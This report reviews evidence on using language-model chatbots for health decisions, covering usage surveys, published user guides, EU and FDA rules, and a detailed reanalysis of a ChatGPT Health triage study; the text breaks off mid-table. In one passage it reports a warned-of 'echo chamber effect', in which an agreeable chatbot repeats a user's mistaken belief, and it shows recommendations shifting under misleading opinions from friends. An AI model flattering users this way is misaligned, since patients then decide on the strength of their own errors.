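# Evidence for guidance on using language models in high-stakes decisions, and whether it carries over to agents

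## Language models as advisers in high-stakes decisions

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow requests. People consult these chatbots about symptoms, contracts and savings. Doctors, hospitals and patient groups have responded with user-facing guidance, which consists of instructions for the person using a model rather than rules for its developer, such as "check the sources" and "form your own view first". Each instruction is based on the assumption that following it leads to better decisions. So far, researchers have tested that assumption mostly in medicine.

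### Prompts and retrieval

A prompt is the text a user gives a model, including the question and any background or documents. The model works from the prompt and from what it absorbed in training, so a fact the user leaves out may never enter the answer. A physician interviewed in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) gave the example of someone who types that they are always tired and asks which supplements help. That person will probably get a list of iron, B12 and vitamin D, and may get no hint that thyroid disease, sleep apnea or depression could be the cause. The example illustrates how a reasonable answer to the wrong question can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

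Many systems use retrieval, which means they search the web or a chosen library, add the passages they find to the prompt, and write an answer from them, usually with links. For example, OpenEvidence, a widely used American tool for clinicians, searches medical journals and treatment guidelines and summarizes what it finds, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. Retrieval gives users sources to check, but the summary can still be wrong, for instance by overstating what a small study found.

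### Decision support and high stakes

In decision support, a system informs a choice that a person still makes. Automation bias is accepting the system's output without enough scrutiny, so that its errors become the user's. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. An instruction that makes people more suspicious of everything a model produces will reduce automation bias but may increase under-reliance by as much, which a count of errors avoided would not show.

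A decision is high-stakes when a wrong choice can do serious harm that is hard to reverse. Two lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, allege this kind of harm. Tanatarova reports that a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, alleged in July 2026 that the chatbot's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. In October the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, alleged that the chatbot had given her dangerous advice.

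In high-stakes decisions, some errors are also usually more harmful than others. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advising more. An unnecessary trip to the emergency department takes an evening and perhaps leads to a large bill, whereas a missed embolism can kill. Similarly, in law, a missed filing deadline can end a claim, while an unneeded call to a lawyer costs a fee. The cost ratio is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral.

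### Three audiences

Members of the public usually cannot judge a medical or legal answer by its content, so guidance for them has to rely on steps that require no expertise, such as opening a link or asking a professional. Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide* describes one example, the SMART guide, which has five steps for users of health chatbots.

Professionals can evaluate an answer, and they are responsible for the patient or client. It makes sense to ask a doctor to read the cited paper and decide whether it applies to their patient, but most patients could not do this themselves.

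Hospitals, law firms and other organizations that deploy a tool choose the product and set the conditions of its use. MaineHealth, an American hospital system, advises its doctors not to enter protected health information into OpenEvidence, Mint reports. In England, some of the regional bodies that plan NHS services forbid all use of AI and others encourage it, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. Unlike individuals, organizations can also change the software or the workflow so that a check happens even when people forget the instruction.

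### How many people use models for health

Four surveys from 2026 give the best picture of public use. KFF (2026), an American health research organization, asked in late February about use over the past year and in May about monthly use. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) covers people who ever use a chatbot for any of eight health reasons. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) includes a narrower question about people who consulted a chatbot instead of a general practitioner (GP) or another NHS service.

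| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, first poll | 24 Feb–2 March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Used AI for health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, second poll | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 US adults | Use AI for health advice at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Ever use a chatbot for health | 34% |
| King's College London | 24–30 March 2026 | 2,093 UK adults | Used a chatbot instead of a GP or NHS service | 15% |

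The American figures are similar, but they come from different questions and should not be read as a trend. The only like-for-like comparison is between KFF's own surveys, in which monthly use has nearly doubled from 17% in June 2024.

People mostly use chatbots this way to find information, but some of this use directly affects whether they get care. In the Pew Research Center survey, 15% of all adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Among people who had used AI for physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. About one user in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and 38% of users under 30 said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. A suggestion to see a doctor is weak advice for people who use a chatbot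 because they don't have a doctor.

The British survey has the most worrying number, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Of 866 people who had used a chatbot for health advice, 21% said they had decided against seeking professional help because of something it said, while 76% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek it. King's College London acknowledges that some of those who stayed away will have had complaints too minor to need a doctor. The survey results don't distinguish them from the people who should have gone.

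Estimates of how many clinicians use AI depend heavily on what surveyors count as use. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 and reported that over 80% use AI professionally. The detailed results in AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) show that the exact figure, 81%, includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 72% reported at least one actual use, with 39% using AI for summaries of research and standards of care and 17% for help with diagnosis.

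British GPs report lower use. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,005 UK GPs in January 2025, found that 25% used generative AI tools in clinical practice. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners ran a larger survey in 2025, which 2,108 GPs answered, according to the RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. In that survey, 28% used AI for some purpose, but only 8% used it to make clinical decisions, as King's College London notes. Both surveys are old for this field.

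Usage logs avoid the problem of what people remember or admit. A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026 examined 271 million queries that 952,008 American clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. By the account in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, though it did not fund the work, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*

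In the logs, about 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics, and 73% of anesthesiologists' queries were about topics outside anesthesiology. Doctors often use the tool for subjects they know less about, where telling them to rely on their clinical judgment is less helpful.

### Terms for reading the evidence

Surveys and logs measure how much people use language models. To find out whether people decide well, researchers usually use vignettes, which are short written cases with an agreed correct answer. A vignette might describe a 30-year-old with a stiff neck and a sudden headache, the worst of her life, and ask what she should do. The agreed answer is to seek emergency care. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) describes a large study in which a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute gave each of 1,298 UK adults one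 of ten such cases, including a common cold and gallstones. Vignettes make it possible to score people's decisions, but they lose some realism because they give the reader the relevant facts, while a real patient has to work out which facts are relevant.

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that a person or system catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies sent to emergency care. Suppose a chatbot gives advice on 100 vignettes, of which 10 are emergencies. It sends 8 of the 10 to emergency care, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also sends 18 of the other 90, so its false-alarm rate is 20%. A more cautious chatbot catches 9 emergencies but raises 36 false alarms, so its sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 40%. The cautious chatbot catches one more emergency but makes 18 more unnecessary referrals, so it is the better choice only if a missed emergency is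 more than 18 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Anyone who writes "if in doubt, go to the emergency department" is making a judgment about how much worse a missed emergency is, whether or not they realize it.

A randomized trial tests whether an instruction causes a change. Researchers might recruit 400 people, randomly choose who is advised to write down their own view before consulting a chatbot, and compare how often each group chooses the right level of medical care. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, education and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the advice. A survey comparing people who happen to write down their views with people who don't is weaker evidence, because the first group may already be more careful.

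Trials often report their results as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, against 14% of insured adults. The odds are 30/70, or 0.43, for the uninsured and 14/86, or 0.16, for the insured, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.6. The uninsured were only about 2.1 times as likely to use AI this way (30% divided by 14%), and the gap between the two measures widens as the behavior becomes more common. Uninsured adults also tend to be younger, so this odds ratio does not show that lacking insurance leads people to use chatbots.

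A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because researchers studied a sample instead of everyone. KFF gives its 32% a margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 29% to 35%. By convention, researchers calculate such intervals so that about 95 in 100 would contain the true figure if they repeated the study many times. Smaller groups give wider intervals. For the 407 people in the poll who had used AI for physical health, the margin is 6 points. When the interval around an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. The interval doesn't account for other sources of error, such as faulty memory or a badly worded question.

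### From advice to action

An agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools and can change things outside the conversation. If a model suggests an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic, the doctor can see the allergy in the record and prescribe another drug. If an agent chooses the same antibiotic and sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself, the doctor has no chance to catch the mistake unless someone designed the system to stop and wait. Products are moving in this direction. OpenEvidence has added prescription features to its search tool, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The public may not object. Tanatarova reports that in a Pew survey released in October 2026, majorities of Americans said they would accept AI refilling prescriptions.

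Nearly all current guidance assumes that a person reads the model's answer and then decides. Anyone who writes or judges an instruction therefore has to ask what evidence should support it before users are told to follow it, and whether it still works when the system acts instead of only advising.

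## What current guides tell users, and what evidence each instruction needs

Published guides to health chatbots agree on most points. They advise people to use a chatbot for learning and preparation, avoid using it in emergencies, protect their privacy, check its answers and talk to a professional. The guides that explain how their advice was developed describe consultation, literature reviews and expert agreement. They do not describe trials in which some people received the guide and others did not.

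The advice may still be right. Some instructions need no trial to justify them, such as telling a person with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. But many others depend on assumptions about how people and models behave, which researchers can test.

### Guides for the public

The most elaborate project is the Health Chatbot Users' Guide, whose five steps spell SMART. *Building The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* (Khair, Kale and colleagues, 2026) announced it in *Nature Health* in February. Researchers in Birmingham lead it with experts from over 20 institutions, and three members of the public are co-investigators, according to the University of Birmingham's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*. In March, Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) reported that the team planned to agree on the best and worst uses of chatbots,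 survey experts and then approve the final advice. By then the team had identified three "red lines": entering identifiable information, using a chatbot in a medical emergency and asking it to calculate a dose.

Qazinform summarizes the five steps of the finished guide:

- Slow down and think. Decide what you want to learn before you open the chatbot.
- Make your questions clear. Give context, such as how long symptoms have lasted, and ask for plain language.
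- Ask yourself what you are sharing. Leave out your name, address and identification numbers, and be careful with medical records.
- Remember to check the facts. Ask for links to reliable medical sources, open them, and look at the date and the organization behind them.
- Talk to a real person when needed. Tell the clinician that you used a chatbot, and never change prescribed medication on its advice alone.

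A UK survey for the guide found that 43.7% of adults had asked a chatbot a health question in the previous year. That is a good reason to write a guide, but it doesn't measure whether these five steps help. Public involvement can make instructions clearer and catch advice that some people could not follow. Expert agreement is useful too, but experts can all share the same untested assumption.

In May, the American Medical Association (2026) gave patients five prompts to copy. Patients can use them to ask for the common causes of a symptom, a simple explanation of a medical term, information that fits their age and circumstances, a comparison of treatments, or a list of questions for the doctor. The association attributes the advice to "best practices" and recent advances in health tools, and it reports no test of the prompts. Healthdirect, Australia's government-funded health advice service,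 offers five nearly identical prompts in *Using AI to better understand health information*, so the agreement between the two guides hardly counts as two independent judgments.

Both organizations warn against relying on AI for diagnosis, yet the first prompt in each set asks for possible causes of the user's symptoms. A worried patient may take the first cause listed as the answer instead of treating the list as a starting point, as a doctor would. This is also one of the most common uses, with a quarter of American adults telling Pew Research Center that they use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms.

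Instructions to give context can also conflict with instructions to protect privacy. A chatbot can take account of a blood thinner only if the user mentions it. Users can usually follow both instructions by giving the clinical facts and leaving out identifying details. But Healthdirect also advises against sharing a full medical history, so users who follow that advice have to guess which parts matter.

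Some of the advice consists of claims about models rather than instructions. Healthdirect says that AI can't tell how serious symptoms are, and Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?* warns that ChatGPT sometimes makes up references. New tests can overturn claims like these. The Sydney group's advice to ignore the chatbot's confident tone will probably last longer, because it would still be sensible if the model were rarely wrong.

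### Guides for clinicians and organizations

Guides for professionals mostly classify uses by who is using the model or by how much harm an error could do. *ELCAP*, the framework of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), classifies them by user. Twenty experts developed *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025) through a literature review and a Delphi process, in which participants answer questionnaires over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing the group's, until they broadly agree. They finished in February 2025, so the models they had in mind are now old.

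The panel separated tools for patients, tools for health professionals, and systems that run in the background of an institution. It wants tools for professionals and background systems to be systematically validated and continuously monitored. It wants patient tools to complement professional advice and be part of a supervised care pathway. A patient who uses ChatGPT at home can't arrange that supervision, though a cancer center can for a chatbot it provides.

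Mohammad and colleagues (2026), writing in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, classify clinical uses by potential harm and ask for more oversight at each of four levels:

| Risk | Examples | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Explaining asthma, scheduling appointments | Approved prompt templates, a person's sign-off before material goes out |
| Moderate | Summarizing records, checking drug interactions, symptom checkers | A clinician's confirmation before output enters care, training about automation bias |
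| High | Personalized treatment recommendations, discharge summaries | Formal clinical validation, monitoring, a procedure for model updates |
| Critical | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing | No routine use without regulatory approval, safety trials and a way for a person to override the system |

The scheme borrows concepts from medical device regulation and does not calculate the probability of harm, so the risk level assigned to each use is a matter of judgment. Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, the scheme classifies symptom checkers that suggest how urgently patients need care as only a moderate risk, although underestimating the urgency can kill. The safeguard at that level is a clinician's review, which a patient using a symptom checker alone doesn't have.

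The guides differ in what they are based on. None of their published descriptions includes a test of the instructions themselves, either on models or in a trial with users.

| Guide | Intended users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMART guide | Public | Public involvement and expert consensus, with a survey of how many people use chatbots |
| American Medical Association prompts | Patients | "Best practices", with no method described |
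| Healthdirect prompts | Public | Wording close to the American prompts, with no separate test described |
| ESMO guidance | Oncology professionals and institutions | Literature review and consensus among 20 experts |
| Mohammad and colleagues | Clinicians and institutions | Concepts from device regulation and clinical judgment |

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into duties for companies. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop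 it, and remain aware of automation bias.

These provisions do little for patients who consult a chatbot on their own. The instructions for use are for "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the purpose its provider intends. The Act's high-risk list includes software for triaging emergency patients and systems that assess creditworthiness, but it normally doesn't cover a general chatbot that someone asks about chest pain.

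The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, also gave companies more time to comply. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Federal law exempts decision support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and its purpose must be to support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets these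 conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. In its view, a time-critical decision leaves a clinician too little time for an independent review. Software that advises patients directly cannot use this exemption.

Both sets of rules are about whether a person *can* check the system. They do not ensure that the person will check or will recognize an error. If a search tool links every sentence to a journal article, doctors can review the basis of its advice, but they might never open a link.

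### Breaking an instruction into links

An instruction needs evidence for every step between what the user should do and what should improve as a result. That evidence should come from studies that measured each step with users, tools and decisions similar to those the instruction covers. Where no such study exists, the instruction depends on a guess at that step.

For "ask for sources and check them", the chain has four links:

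1. The user asks for sources and opens them.
2. The model responds as hoped, with real sources that bear on the question.
3. The user judges correctly whether the sources support the answer.
4. The user makes a better decision as a result.

Click logs would be the best evidence on whether people open sources. Surveys are weaker evidence, but they show that people often act against their own stated concerns. In KFF's poll of February and March 2026, 41% of those who use AI for health information said they had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had, 65% also said they were concerned about its privacy. So a guide could make people worry about a risk without changing what they do. KFF's results don't show how many of these people had read any guidance, or whether they removed their names before uploading.

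Model tests can show whether the model responds as hoped. Qazinform describes one from February 2026, in which researchers put 222 patient questions to four chatbots and examined all 888 responses. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% of the answers contained unsafe advice. This measures how often users would have unsafe advice to catch. A test of the sources would need to check whether each link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the particular claim. Counting broken links is easy, but it misses the more dangerous failures. Joseph Alderman, the anesthetist who founded the SMART project, similarly says in Nutrition Insight's *World’s first AI chatbot safety guide underway* that it is hard to know how often chatbots invent things, because some inventions are obvious and others are subtle.

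Guides probably neglect the user's judgment more than any other part of checking an answer. According to Qazinform's summary of the SMART guide, users should check a source's date and whether it comes from a recognized health organization. Suppose a chatbot answers that ibuprofen is fine with a certain blood pressure drug, and links to a national health service's page about ibuprofen. The page is recent and official, so it passes both checks. But it also contains a warning about that combination, which the user will find only by reading the page with the question in mind.

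A study by Apple may provide some evidence here, though it has no results yet. WOKV's *Apple launches an AI health tool as part of a research study* describes an app that answers health questions with linked citations to peer-reviewed research. Participants rate the answers and complete occasional surveys, which Apple will use to study trust and understanding. Ratings could miss misunderstandings, since people who misread a source may still be confident that they understood it. A stronger test would give participants some answers that contradict the linked source and count how many notice.

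The closest evidence on the final decision is the Oxford trial, in which people with a chatbot chose no better than people using their normal sources. But the trial tested access to a chatbot rather than advice about how to use one. To test the instruction, researchers would give everyone the same chatbot and tell only one randomly chosen group to check the sources.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot a health question and 100 of them get a seriously wrong answer. If 30% of people open the sources, that is 30 of the 100. In 80% of those cases the source contains the information that reveals the error, which leaves 24. Half of these people notice it, and two-thirds of those who notice make the right decision in the end. The instruction has then corrected 8 of the 100 errors:

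0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.67 ≈ 0.08

Of the 900 people with good answers, 270 also open the sources. If one in 30 of them misreads a source and rejects good advice, the instruction makes 9 decisions worse. Whether it does more good than harm then depends on how serious the two kinds of mistake are.

With the same numbers, persuading twice as many people to open the sources would double the corrected errors to 16, but also double the harmful rejections to 18. Teaching people to judge sources better, so that three-quarters notice the error instead of half, would raise the corrected errors to 12 without adding any rejections. A campaign may therefore help more by teaching people to judge sources than by only repeating "check the sources".

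Each rate in such a calculation has to come from people who reached that step in the chain. People who open links without being told to may be more careful readers than average, so measuring how well they judge sources could overestimate how well others would do after reading a guide.

It can also help to change the instruction so that it depends on fewer things going right. Alderman recommends that people sometimes go to other trusted sources, such as the World Health Organization or Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Someone who looks up the condition there doesn't need the chatbot to supply a reliable link. This may be especially useful when the user's question already contained a theory. The Birmingham team warns of an "echo chamber effect", in which a chatbot designed to be agreeable repeats the user's mistaken belief instead of challenging it. However, an independent search takes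 more effort, so fewer people may do it.

### Other instructions need other evidence

The instruction "Don't enter your name or address" is meant to protect privacy, so nobody has to show that it improves medical decisions. The important questions are whether people follow it and whether they leave out too much. If they also stop mentioning their medication, the answers will get worse. Researchers could check both by comparing the questions people write with and without the instruction.

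Telling people never to use a chatbot in an emergency assumes that they know they are in one. Someone whose leg is bleeding heavily will know, but someone with a sore calf and slight breathlessness, which could be signs of a blood clot, may be asking the chatbot to find out. Researchers could test the instruction with vignettes that include emergencies that aren't obvious, and measure both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. A list of specific warning signs might work better than a general ban, but it would also need testing.

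To test ready-made prompts, researchers need to compare the answers people get with and without them. If the prompts improve the answers, researchers still have to find out whether people use them when they are worried, and whether they understand the longer answers the prompts may produce. The instruction to tell a clinician about the chatbot is meant to let the clinician correct misunderstandings. Whether it works depends on how the clinician responds, so the evidence should come from consultations.

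Even without a large trial, a plausible argument and a few known cases of harm can be enough to justify a warning that takes a second to read and has no downside. The more time, money or useful advice people lose by following an instruction, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

### Ranking the kinds of evidence

Studies can be ranked by how much of the chain they cover. The table runs from the most complete coverage to the least.

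| Evidence | User follows the instruction | Model responds as hoped | User judges correctly | Decision improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in care | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for real patients |
| Trials with people | Yes, under study conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes, in invented cases |
| Simulated users | No | Yes, in a conversation | No | No |
| Model tests | No | Yes, with the researchers' wording | No | No |
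| Incident reports | Single cases | Single cases | Single cases | Single cases |

Model tests are cheap and quick, and researchers can repeat them whenever a new model comes out. Their weakness is that researchers, rather than users, write the questions and read the answers. The Oxford team reports in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. Someone who relied only on the first figure would conclude that users need hardly any guidance.

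In tests with simulated users, a second model plays the patient and talks to the chatbot. These tests reveal problems that appear only over several messages, such as the chatbot failing to ask about an important symptom. But a simulated patient doesn't get frightened, skim a long answer or remember only the reassuring part. The Oxford team concluded that neither benchmarks nor these simulations could adequately replace testing with people.

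Trials with people can cover every step from the instruction to a stated decision, if researchers record each one. A trial that measures only the final choice may show that an instruction failed, but not why. Researchers then need the conversation logs, and perhaps a model test, to find out whether people ignored the instruction, the model gave them bad sources, or they misjudged good ones.

Trials in clinical care, such as a recent one in Kenyan clinics, can measure what happens to actual patients, but they are slow and expensive. By the time the results appear, the clinic may be using a different model, although the findings about human behavior may stay valid longer.

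Incident reports are last because they can't show how often something happens. The lawsuits against OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism and a patient with epilepsy contain allegations about single cases, and nobody knows how many people got good advice in similar situations. But such reports can reveal a danger researchers hadn't thought to test. If several people stopped taking a drug after talking to a chatbot, that would justify a warning while someone designs a proper study.

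The ranking only helps if researchers describe what they did. Someone writing guidance can't do much with "ChatGPT answered 80% of questions correctly" without knowing which version the researchers used and how they worded the questions. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems for studies that evaluate chatbots' health advice. The team systematically reviewed existing studies, revised a draft through a Delphi process with 531 participants, settled the content in panel meetings with 48 people and then piloted the checklist.

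The CHART items most useful for judging an instruction cover the model's identity and details, the prompt design, how researchers submitted the questions, and how they scored the answers. Readers can use these to see whether the test resembles what the public does. But CHART is a reporting standard, and a complete report does not guarantee a good study. Researchers could fill in every item for a multiple-choice test that has little to do with how patients use chatbots.

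### Who should be responsible?

Some critics would object to writing guidance for users at all. A developer decides how a chatbot responds to alarming symptoms and whether it shows its sources. If the chatbot does these things badly, writing a guide means asking users to compensate for a defect they didn't cause and can't fix. When something goes wrong, the developer can also point out that the user ignored the instructions.

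Companies already give instructions that have this effect. According to The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT should never be a substitute for medical care, but the company had not answered questions about whether its health product could recognize when to send someone to a professional. The Week concluded that the "onus is on the user". Public opinion may not put much pressure on developers either. In UK polling published by King's Health Partners (2026), only 6% of people would hold the AI's developer primarily responsible, while 20% favored shared responsibility. Graham Lord, the organization's executive director, told Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice* that the blame often falls on clinicians.

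Digital Health Insights reports that, according to OpenAI, 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. An improvement to the model reaches everyone who uses it, including people who would not read or follow a guide.

The SMART team's answer is harm reduction, which means making a risky activity safer when people are going to do it anyway. On the podcast Global Perspectives on Digital Health, Alderman argued that avoiding all risk is impossible because millions of patients already use these tools, and that it is not physicians' place to forbid them. The University of Birmingham describes a "governance vacuum" in which people have to separate good advice from bad by themselves. On this view, waiting for developers or regulators to act before writing guidance would leave current users with nothing. Alderman also points out that ordinary care has risks, including waits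 of over 12 hours in emergency departments. The balance of risks and benefits also differs for people who can get little or no care.

Alderman does not offer the guide as a replacement for regulation. He argues that when a patient uses a chatbot without a doctor, both the patient and the company take on responsibilities they may not have had before. He also allows that current rules may be right to make approval difficult for language models. He gives a strong reason for fixing problems at their source: a faulty algorithm could affect millions of patients in a morning, while a doctor who keeps making the same mistake might affect a few hundred over a career.

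The harm-reduction argument is convincing only if the guidance reduces harm. If hardly anyone opens the sources, or if those who do can't judge them, a guide shifts the blame to users without making anyone safer. Trials of the instructions would help settle this disagreement, which is partly about facts.

It's also unclear who should teach people to use these tools. Flashman notes that the NHS has no obvious mandate to train the public to use commercial AI products, but asks whether it should help anyway because its patients already use them.

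Software may be able to carry out some of these instructions for the user. According to WOKV, Apple says that its study app removes identifying information before a question reaches OpenEvidence, and the app shows citations alongside its answers. Users therefore don't have to ask for sources, and their privacy depends less on remembering to leave out personal details. They still have to open the citations and check whether the sources support the answer.

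## Reading tests of the model without a user

News reports usually reduce a model test to one percentage, which can depend heavily on the cases the researchers chose and the required answer format. One example is a dispute over ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

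The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team then produced 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing four details: the patient's race, their sex, whether they faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether the message included a misleading opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. This gave 960 responses in total.

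The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, which stood for monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians on the research team independently set the correct answers from clinical guidelines and agreed closely. Half the vignettes had one correct answer, and the rest had two acceptable answers at neighboring levels of urgency.

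Where only one level was correct, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the range. It chose correctly in 93.0% of responses for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who needed one within 24–48 hours. For patients who could stay at home, it was right in only 35.2% of responses and advised seeing a doctor in the rest. For emergencies, it was right in 48.4% of the 64 responses and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in the other 33.

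### Sixty-four responses, two conditions

The 64 emergency responses come from four vignettes that describe only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the result for each vignette.

| Condition | Version | Under-triaged |
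|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With test results | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

The last row comes from an extra test that the team ran on 27 January, after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. OpenAI may have changed the model by then.

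The 64 responses are far from independent. A question about an asthma attack in an insured man is nearly the same as one about the same attack in an uninsured man, so testing 16 variants reveals little more about which emergencies the chatbot misses than testing one. The test therefore provides only two observations of this, a miss rate of 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. The confidence interval around 51.6% would run from about 39% to 64% if the responses were independent, but an interval calculated from these two rates would cover everything from 0% to 100%.

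The average also depends on which conditions the researchers picked. Adding the four textbook emergencies lowers it to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in general, because the researchers didn't sample these conditions from the emergencies people bring to it.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model had not really faced 960 tests if most of the variations made no difference to its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the small emergency sample limited the precision of their rates, but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. That is a good reason to take the asthma result seriously, but it doesn't make the 51.6% figure more precise.

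The 16 variants are much better at showing what a changed detail does, since the rest of the vignette stays the same. In cases with two acceptable answers, the recommendation changed in 32 of 240 responses when the vignette included a misleading opinion from friends or family, and in 8 of 240 when it didn't. The change was four times as common with the opinion, but the published odds ratio is much larger, at 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because the statistical model compares responses within the same vignette. Of the 32 changed recommendations, 30 were still medically acceptable, and the researchers found no significant effect in cases with only one correct answer.

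Adding test results raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Much of the gain came from patients who could stay at home. ChatGPT Health told 95.3% of them to see a doctor when it had only their symptoms, and 34.4% when it also had reassuring results. This seems to support telling people to include their test results, but in ketoacidosis, all the misses occurred when results were included. ChatGPT Health often named the condition correctly, then treated stable vital signs as a reason to wait.

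The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line to patients who described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared at least once for only 4 of 14 vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. A guide should not let people assume that a chatbot will recognize a crisis and flag it, or that there is no crisis if no banner appears.

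### Did the exam format cause the failures?

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the reported failure came from how the researchers prompted the model. The researchers demanded a single-letter answer and forbade follow-up questions, which real users don't do.

The first version of their paper made the stronger claim that the format was responsible, not the models' capability. It relied on 17 new scenarios and five other models, which scored 70.1% on ordinary patient messages and 63.6% under the exam rules. The most striking result came from an asthma case, where three of the models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

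The team then ran all 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, insurance and so on, through six models. It kept the medical facts the same and changed the wording and the form of the answer. The free-text answers needed independent judging, so two language models converted each one to a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers | Emergencies under-triaged |
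|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

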